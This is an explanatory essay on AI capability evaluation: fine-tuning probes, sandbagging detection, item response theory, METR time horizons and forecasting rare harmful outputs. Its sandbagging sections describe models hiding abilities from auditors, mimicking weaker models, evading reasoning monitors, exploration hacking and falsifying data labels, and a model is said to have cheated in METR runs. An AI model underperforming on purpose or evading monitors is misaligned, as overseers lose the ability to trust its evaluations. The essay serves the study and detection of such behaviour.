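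This method doesn't require deciding whether fine-tuning revealed the skill or taught it. Some of the improvement may well come from teaching, but the researchers reduce the effect of teaching by extending the curve towards almost no training.

They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger open models had already shown emergence, so they could check the predictions. The predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) of the true value on all four. In the best cases, they could predict emergence using models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. This is encouraging, but a developer who wants to predict a dangerous skill won't have the answer to check against, and the next model may use much more than four times the computation of existing ones. The method also needs training examples for the skill, and it can't make a prediction if every existing model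 stays at chance even after fine-tuning, because there is then no curve to extend.

### When a probe fails

A model that still can't do a task after fine-tuning may lack the ability, or the training may have been inadequate. The training data may have had too few examples or too many mistakes, or the learning rate may have been wrong. When Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, they recovered the knowledge only after searching training settings more extensively than they had elsewhere. A tester who tried only one setting might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

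Testers can check their procedure on a model that is known to have the ability but doesn't show it. *The Elicitation Game*, for example, uses models trained to reveal an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If fine-tuning brings out the ability in such a model but not in the one under test, the failure is stronger evidence that the tested model lacks the ability. If fine-tuning fails on both, the tester has learnt little about either model. Success on the known model may not carry over, though, because an ability that researchers hid on purpose might be easier to recover than one that nobody knows about.

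A failed probe therefore shows only that the model didn't reach a given score with these examples, this training method and this amount of computation. That can still be useful, because if a skilled team has failed after months of trying, an amateur with the same examples will probably fail too.

For decisions about misuse, the cost of obtaining an ability can matter more than where it came from. If 500 dollars of fine-tuning on public data can get a model to write working attack software, the danger is much the same whether the training revealed the skill or taught it. The distinction matters more when the data are hard to get. An attacker may be able to bring out a latent skill with examples from a related, harmless subject, but teaching a missing skill requires examples that contain the dangerous knowledge.

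## What if a model performs below its ability?

A model that fails a fine-tuning probe may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging. Sandbagging means performing below ability, either strategically or because of training. If a model sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

Low scores have other causes too. A model may openly refuse a task, in which case testers can count the refusals. In plain under-elicitation, the prompt, tools or budget are inadequate, but nothing in the model works against a high score. A language model may also imitate a weak writer, because it learnt to continue text in the style of whoever seems to be writing. This might explain why some models studied by Perez and colleagues gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

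A developer might train a model to sandbag in order to fool auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that sandbagging could also happen by accident. Training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it, and training against refusals may stop open refusals but not quiet underperformance. A model might also underperform because a low score serves some goal it has acquired.

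### Hiding an ability on purpose

Sandbagging is the difference between a model's score and its ability, and *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that the ability may be unknown. Researchers get around this by building model organisms, which are models with a known flaw, such as the password-locked models used to check fine-tuning probes. The score with the password then shows what an elicitation method should be able to reach without it. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express the result as

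recovery = (score after elicitation − score while hiding) / (score with password − score while hiding).

If a model scores 20% while hiding its ability, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80%. The password must not help with the task itself, or the model's higher score might come from that help.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used a password to hide abilities in programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining bugs, mostly in models with about 7 billion parameters. They then tried to recover the abilities by fine-tuning, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations,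 probably because a single letter contains much less information than a worked solution.

The demonstrations had to be good. When Greenblatt's team took them from a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations the team used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in a similar way, by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 had abilities that the earlier model lacked, the test might have missed part of them.

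Without good demonstrations, the researchers could still use reinforcement learning if they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs, but it worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model almost never solved a problem.

*The Elicitation Game* compared fine-tuning with two methods that don't change a model's weights, prompting and activation steering. Steering alters the model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers also built a new kind of model organism, called circuit-broken, that resists elicitation better than an ordinary password-locked model. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever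 testers can do it, and their results suggest that combining methods helps.

### An audit of five models

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could identify such models without being told. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three didn't hide any ability, but to mislead the auditors, the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

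A separate blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 hours in which they could train them. The team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. A classification counted as correct if they gave a sandbagger at least 90% or an honest model at most 50%.

| Model | What it did | Probability without training | Probability with training |
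|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right before training and two afterwards. At the end of the first phase, they said Cedar was the only model fit for release. The percentages may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident accusations.

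Cedar was hard to catch because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. In one question, it had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. It gave the right answer, 11, with its password and 8 without it, and the wrong answer would have looked like an ordinary slip. The auditors mistook Yew's ordinary failures for sandbagging because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already trusted, padded to look bigger.

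Changing the prompt didn't help much. The auditors expected sandbaggers to improve more than honest models, but many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the honest models' scores by as much or more. Probes did better. A probe is a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for a pattern, in this case one associated with deception. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives in other models, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

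Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored Cedar's full performance, and the auditors changed their minds about the model. They ran out of time to try the method on hacking tasks, but a later check showed that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. Training on other tasks had no such effect on Oak. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning did little when it used a subject in which the model wasn't hiding anything.

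### Why honest models looked guilty

The same training raised Baobab's score by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, although Baobab was hiding nothing. It also added 10 points to the trusted model's score on a reasoning task. Since fine-tuning can teach as well as reveal, an improvement has two possible parts:

rise in score = ability the model was hiding + ordinary gain from training.

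Suppose an honest model's score rises from 40% to 50% because the demonstration shows it how to lay out an answer. Training also raises a sandbagging model's score from 40% to 50%, but that model could have scored 50% all along. The testers see the same 10-point rise in both.

If sandbagging is rare, most of the models with such a rise in score will be honest. Imagine 100 models, of which five sandbag, and a rule that flags any model whose score rises by at least 10 points. If the rule flags all five sandbaggers and one in five of the 95 honest models, 19 of the 24 flagged models will be honest. Testers could require a larger rise, but they would then miss sandbaggers that hide only a little of their ability.

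A large rise also doesn't show how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its score on hacking tasks by only 13 points, so more than half of the 35-point rise from training must have had another cause. The procedure probably exaggerated some gains, because the auditors trained each model for many rounds and kept the version that scored best on the test.

Testers don't need to separate the two parts of the rise if they only want to know what a model can do, and Taylor's team recommends training models on the tested task for that purpose. A developer still has reason to separate them, because a model that underperforms on purpose may be untrustworthy in other work.

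### Scoring worse than a guesser

Neuropsychologists can detect people who fake an impairment by giving them a test with two possible answers to each question. Somebody who knows nothing should get about half right. On 100 questions, the chance of getting 35 or fewer right by guessing is about 0.2%. A person who scores that low has probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models, with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would give 10%. No model scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

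Of the three models, Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction, while Llama 3 followed it by favouring letters in the middle of the list. Llama 3 chose E or F 58% of the time, compared with about 21% when answering normally. Its score rose by 33 points on physics questions whose right answer was E. A habit like this can't push a score far below chance, because a model that always answers E will still be right a tenth of the time if the right answers are spread evenly.

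Qwen and Phi did not avoid right answers when told to underperform, but they could do so when the instruction was more precise. Told to pick the option least likely to be correct, they scored 2.4% and 3.0% in economics.

Larger models might interpret the instruction differently, but a capable sandbagger would have good reason not to score below chance, since a believable low score attracts less attention. Cedar's scores resembled a weaker model's for the same reason. People who fake an impairment also rarely score below chance. A score well below chance is therefore a strong warning, though a language model may only have been following an odd instruction. A score above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging.

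Cacioli suggests looking for shifts in which answer letters a model chooses, a check that would have exposed Llama at once. A follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both a normal spread of letters and a believable score.

### Looking for the switch inside

Even when a sandbagging model's output looks innocent, its internal activity may differ from when it answers honestly. Tan and colleagues looked for such a difference in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, each of which reads a long list of numbers and adds to it. The researchers recorded these numbers as the model answered 40 questions, once honestly and once while sandbagging. They averaged the difference between the two at each layer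 and treated the resulting direction as a signal to underperform.

They then let the model sandbag but reset the signal to its honest value at one layer. This restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96% on new questions. The choice of layer mattered because later layers could write the signal again if the reset came too early, and the model had already computed its answer if the reset came too late.

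The method failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, where hiding the ability involves many layers and much more than one direction. Tan's team recovered the ability in those models by inserting stored internal traces of the password at every layer. The password's exact content mattered surprisingly little, but an auditor would still need a password to take the traces from.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, with 20 billion to 70 billion parameters. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They linked the pairs of heads whose activity varied together most strongly over 400 questions, then sorted the heads into closely linked groups. When the models sandbagged, the links within these groups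 became sparser in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming the groups.

The average share of possible links that ran within a head's own group fell by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24 points, so the smallest drop is only slightly larger than the effect of wording. The 16 results also come from only four models, so they are not fully independent. A stronger result is that switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off randomly chosen heads did, and lowered honest accuracy by no more than 1.25 points.

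Both research teams compared a model's sandbagged answers with its honest ones. An auditor who suspects a model of sandbagging doesn't know when it is being honest, and if she had honest answers to the dangerous questions, she could score those. These methods would be more useful if auditors could use harmless questions to learn what to change in the model, then make the same change when asking dangerous ones. Tan and colleagues took a small step towards this when they chose layers using one set of science questions and got similar recovery on another.

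### Signs in current models

A model that underperforms only on tests has to recognise when it is being tested, and leading models increasingly do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 coding tasks taken from the company's internal use. Astra's private reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

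The rate was much higher in tests of strategic deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. At the second-highest reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for an older model, GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere. According to the blogger thezvi, Anthropic found that *Claude Opus 4.8* also mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, although one measure showed the opposite.

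These figures are based only on what a model writes down, so they may miss cases in which it recognised a test but wrote nothing about it. But recognising a test doesn't necessarily lead a model to underperform, since students usually try harder when they know they are sitting an exam.

There is better evidence that Astra *can* sandbag than that it does. When OpenAI instructed the model to underperform, Astra did so without alerting other models that monitored its reasoning or actions and were designed specifically to catch sandbagging. The AI news publication Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

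This is partly because Astra has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while they reasoned, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra can also do harder tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so monitors may still be able to detect underperformance on tasks that require long reasoning.

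There is less evidence that models sandbag without being told to. Niyigaba and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed in contrived situations, though nobody had explicitly instructed them to. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. The models were sabotaging a task rather than hiding an ability, but they did produce bad work that they could have done properly. AISI looked for cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted and found none.

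Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. His job is a reason to take the worry seriously, but the worry isn't a measurement. OpenAI points out that deliberate underperformance is hard to distinguish from lack of ability based on a model's actions alone.

### Would real sandbagging look like this?

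Most of what researchers know about detecting and removing sandbagging comes from models that they trained or instructed to do it. Sandbagging that develops by itself might work differently. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, whereas a model with a goal might have to work out when to underperform, on which tasks and by how much. Taylor and colleagues think this could make the second kind of model easier to catch, because it may have to reason about its plan where a monitor can read it. In 2025, they thought models of the time probably couldn't sandbag undetected without special training. That is less reassuring given that Astra evaded monitors, although it did so only when told to sandbag.

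The hidden ability may also be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the tested tasks before locking them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. In their separate experiment with tiny models, abilities hidden from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as abilities hidden by later fine-tuning, although the total was still small.

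The objection is weaker if a developer hides an ability in order to deceive auditors, because the developer would be doing much the same as the researchers did. It is also weaker if a developer tries to remove an ability and accidentally hides it instead. It matters most for a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal.

Researchers can get closer to that case by giving a model a reason to underperform instead of a password. The prompt in *Propensities Please* gives the model the goal of helping as many users as possible and says that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would lead to its modification. The experiment compares the model's answers to plain questions with its answers to questions that carry a note. The note says that the model has already answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer will lead to the removal of its ability to sabotage research.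 If the questions are otherwise alike, a lower score on those with the note is evidence that the model is responding to the threat. However, the prompt also tells the model to underperform covertly, so the experiment can't show whether a model would think of doing so itself.

A model with a goal might resist training meant to reveal its full ability. In reinforcement learning, it could deliberately fail so that there are no successes to reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. If testers trained it on demonstrations instead, it might perform well on the demonstrated tasks but keep underperforming on others.

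## Can results on tested tasks predict results on untested ones?

Testers have results only for the tasks they ran, but users will give the model others. A model's average test score is the simplest prediction of how well it will do on new tasks, but it doesn't show which ones the model will get right. DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on problems from the AIME mathematics contest, for example, didn't indicate which problems it would solve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, add that such an average is an even poorer guide to results on other benchmarks, because it depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

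Better prediction requires separating the two. Statisticians do this with latent variables, quantities such as ability that they infer from results because they can't observe them directly.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question, or "item", a difficulty *b*. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − *b*))).

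The chance of success follows a logistic curve. It is 50% when a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties from a table of which models answered which questions correctly, by finding the values that make those results most probable.

Suppose 100 questions have difficulty 0, as estimated from earlier models' answers, and a new model gets 73 of them right. Its estimated ability is log(73/27), or about 1. Another question, which the new model hasn't tried, has difficulty 2, estimated the same way. The model's predicted chance of getting it right is 1 / (1 + *e*), or 27%. Since 100 questions leave some doubt about the model's ability, the 95% range for this prediction is about 19% to 36%.

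The new model had never tried that question, but other models had. A question that no model has tried has no difficulty rating, so the usual method can't make a prediction about it. Zhou and colleagues mention one exception, the linear logistic test model, which calculates difficulty from features of the question.

The estimates also depend on which models are in the table. Factor analysis, a related method, explains scores on many benchmarks by a few shared abilities. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues describe one factor analysis of language models that found three abilities and another that found only one. They think such methods work better for people, because human populations change slowly while new models keep arriving.

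A single scale also cannot represent odd weaknesses. Burden imagines a chess computer that can defeat a world champion but loses to an amateur. The formula gives a player strong enough to beat the champion almost no chance of losing to the amateur, so a tester who relied on it would not expect the loss.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou's team rates questions without using any model's results. Their set of rated questions, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), uses 18 scales. Eleven measure demands on general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five measure demands on areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure things that can make a question harder without requiring more skill. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other is "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person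 would need. Ten easy additions require no more mathematical skill than one, but they give the model ten chances to make a mistake. A separate rating shows how hard the answer is to guess.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and every level has a written description and three sample questions. The language model GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

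To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group the questions by level, leaving out any that are more demanding on some other scale. They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates, and the ability is the level at which the curve passes through 50%. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, which got 62% of the relevant questions on natural science right and had an ability of 4.3. If the test had contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, the model's average would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would have stayed the same.

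An ability estimate of this kind needs results from only one model, but it assumes that the model would always fail questions of level 20. The researchers add this assumption to each curve as an artificial point and give it half the total weight. Estimates above 5, where the scales have no separate levels, depend partly on that point.

Comparing a model's abilities with a benchmark's demands can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on scales for three kinds of reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose typical demands on those scales are 2 or lower. It scored 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 or 5. People have used both benchmarks to make claims about whether language models can "reason", but a yes-or-no answer can't account for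 both results.

### New questions, new tasks and new benchmarks

To predict individual answers, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each of 15 language models. Each classifier uses a question's ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. The researchers compared this approach with two classifiers that use the question's wording. One uses an embedding, a numerical summary of the words, and the other is a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

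The table gives the chance that a classifier assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Predicting the model's average score for every question would give 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the classifier had not seen | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
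| Individual questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On new questions from familiar tasks, the demand ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model did. They did better than the model on new tasks, and by a wider margin on entirely new benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the classifier that used embeddings did slightly worse than chance, presumably because it had learnt links between words and success that held only in the benchmarks it had seen.

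The probabilities based on demand ratings were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, they differed from the actual success rates by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.1 for the fine-tuned model and 11.4 for the embeddings. Such probabilities can be used to estimate how often a model will fail on a new batch of work, even if the classifier can't identify which tasks it will fail.

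Still, a score of 0.747 means the classifier puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. The decline also varied by model. For GPT-4o, the score fell from 0.882 on new questions to 0.826 on new benchmarks, but for the reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions and of tasks that combine demands in different ways. They expect a broader set of questions to fix most of the problem, but they haven't tested this. Harder questions will be needed anyway, because models have improved a great deal since o1.

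### Human working time as the only scale

METR uses a single scale, the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. If a model's horizon is *h* and a task takes a person time *t*, METR (2026) models the chance of success as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))).

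This is the item response formula with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty, plus a slope β that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. However, METR bases the difficulty on how long people take, using estimates where it has no timings, rather than on the models' failures.

The formula is easier to use when written as the odds of success, (*h*/*t*)^β. For a model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the odds on an eight-hour task are 4 to 8, a 33% chance. On a one-hour task they are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so the model's "80% horizon" is one hour.

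The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and it only roughly predicts whether the model will succeed at any single task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length clearly affects whether it can do a task.

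METR also checked how well various curves predict results on tasks left out of the fit. It left out a whole family of similar tasks at a time, because keeping a near-copy of a task in the fit would make the prediction too easy. The most accurate curve used one slope for all models, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each.

### Past the longest tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of METR's test. In March 2026, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. METR had enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30.

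That number is sensitive to results on short tasks. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped to 9 hours, even though its record would have been better. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a model does fail a few, the fitted curve becomes shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

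Other reasonable curves gave estimates for Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the tasks METR has published reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did very well. METR believes those results are genuine. It considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

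The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include several that took people unusually long, so the estimated horizons of the best models may be too high. One rough correction would lower them by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

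In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That was still the tracker's latest entry in early September. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. A horizon of 270 hours would be nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it would depend more on the shape of the fitted curve than on anything Sol did.

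### Forecasting the worst of many queries

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks. Rare failures are a bigger problem for developers, who may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to predict the worst result in a much larger number of queries.

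They start from the fact that a query can be dangerous even if the model's answer was harmless. A model that refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 will look safe in one attempt, but the query has an "elicitation probability" *p* of 0.0001. The forecast depends on how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. It has three steps:

1. Convert each query's probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
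2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ: log P(score > ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative.
3. For *n* queries, find the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back into a probability, *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The theory makes such a line plausible for many distributions but doesn't guarantee it.

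In practice, the line means that −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is an invented case in which it halves:

| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |

The developer would probably have seen no harmful output in the test, but should expect the next 100,000 queries to include one that produces harmful output one time in ten.

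Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models, and on versions of those models that had only the first stage of training, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

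For safety, the direction of the error also matters. The simpler method underestimated the danger 72% of the time. Jones's method did so 34% of the time, so it leans towards false alarms.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate that from the model without sampling any answers. A real attacker would accept any wording. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that would indicate useful instructions. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten).

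Looking only at the worst query can also miss risk that is spread across many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, every query looks safe on its own, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. From tests of 1,000 queries, Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten.

Their longest forecasts covered a little under a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. The researchers think this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far, and ten points near its start would not show a later bend.

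### Does prediction amount to measurement?

Voudouris and colleagues object that statistical models fitted only to scores do not measure what a system is disposed to do, even if they predict well. Item response theory does not start with a hypothesis about what makes a task hard, and its difficulty ratings come from the same failures they are supposed to explain. Two questions can both have a difficulty rating of 2, one because it needs obscure knowledge and the other because it needs a long calculation. If developers give a model a calculator, only the second question becomes easier, and the ratings would not have predicted this.

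Perrier describes a more permissive view of measurement, in which measuring means assigning a value to a quantity within a statistical model of the measuring process. The result need not be a direct reading of something that already existed. By that standard, an item response estimate can count as a measurement if its statistical model is good. Burden adds a practical test, "predictive validity", which is how well an estimate of ability predicts later scores. An estimate that passes this test may be enough for a company that only wants to pick the better of two models for familiar work.

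Demand ratings answer much of the objection because the written scales define in advance what should make a question hard, and the ratings don't depend on which models fail. METR's human timings don't depend on the models' failures either, but they don't show what made a task slow. José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both the paper on the demand-based approach and the paper that raises the objection.

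The ratings don't establish why a model fails, although Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal. The team took its questions from existing benchmarks, where demands tend to rise together. Questions that require a lot of abstraction usually require a lot of logical reasoning too, so when a model fails one, the data can't show which demand was responsible. In the preprint, the team reports that six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set. This makes forecasting easier, but it also makes accurate predictions weak evidence for the other twelve. Testers would need experiments with counterfactual prompting to show that a particular demand causes failures.

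### When the condition itself is new

All these predictions work best for tasks that resemble the tested ones. Predicting success on a five-hour programming task from results on four-hour and six-hour ones is interpolation, and choosing the wrong curve does little harm because there are data on both sides. Under a new kind of condition, a feature that never varied in the tests has a new value, so there are no data on how changing it affects success.

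Suppose the log-odds of success are

θ − *d* + *cz*,

where *d* is the task's demand, and *z* is 1 if the model has to work by looking at a screen and 0 if it works with text. If every test used text, *z* was always 0, and the results are equally compatible with any value of *c*. More tests of the same kind would give a better estimate of θ but no information about *c*.

When METR applied its method outside software, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics. But in a January 2026 note on the limits of the metric, METR reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. With a slope of 1, a model that completes a software task 90% of the time would complete a visual computer task that takes humans equally long only 8% to 18% of the time. No curve fitted to the software tasks could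 have predicted this, however well it predicted other software tasks. The time a task takes humans may not even be the right scale in a new field. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance work, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success on a task and the task's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes.

Jones's forecasts have the same restriction. They assume that users' queries come from the same source as the test queries and differ only in number. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and adjusts the next attempt breaks this assumption. The researchers did not study changes in the source of queries. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, which would help more with ordinary users than with attackers.

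Results also depend on the harness and the token budget. If testers have run a model at several budgets, they can reasonably predict its score at a budget in between, but results from a single harness don't show how much another harness would improve the score.

A good fit also can't rule out sandbagging. If a model answers honestly up to level 3 and deliberately fails everything harder, its results will fit a smooth curve that puts its ability a little above 3, as a weaker model's would. The prediction will be right for as long as the model keeps failing on purpose. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the demand-rating approach to propensities. This could help predict when a model will behave differently, but only if the tests include situations in which it does.

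Testers can at least measure how far off their predictions are on a new kind of task. They can leave out every task of one kind, predict the results from the rest, and repeat this for each kind, as Zhou's team did with benchmarks and METR did with task families. The errors are a fair guide to how large the errors will be on a new benchmark if it differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other. Visual computer use differed from METR's software tasks far more than the families of software tasks differ from each other, so errors measured across those families may be a poor guide to it.

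## What would show that a model cannot do something?

Even a good prediction for a new kind of task leaves some chance that the model will succeed. But before releasing a model, a developer may have to defend the claim that it cannot do something, such as help an amateur make a nerve agent. The evidence for this claim is a record of failed attempts. Its strength depends partly on the number of attempts, but more on how the testers chose them.

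### Three hundred failures in a row

Suppose testers draw *n* tasks at random from a large collection and the model fails them all. If its success rate over the whole collection is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation is good once *n* is above about 30. For 300 failures, the bound is 1%, because a model with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of tests with 300 attempts.

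A ceiling of 1% sounds low, but it permits a great many successes once the model is in wide use.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success rate | Successes permitted in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true success rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But testers would need about 58 million failures in a row to show that the chance of even one success in a million uses is below 5%.

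Researchers use the same rule for drug side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that readers should also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. This matters for tests of models too, because if an automatic grader recognises only half of a model's successes, 300 runs with no recorded success are compatible with a success rate of 2%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, where the numbers are smaller. If only 30 of the 300 tasks involve chemistry, the bound for chemistry is about 10%.

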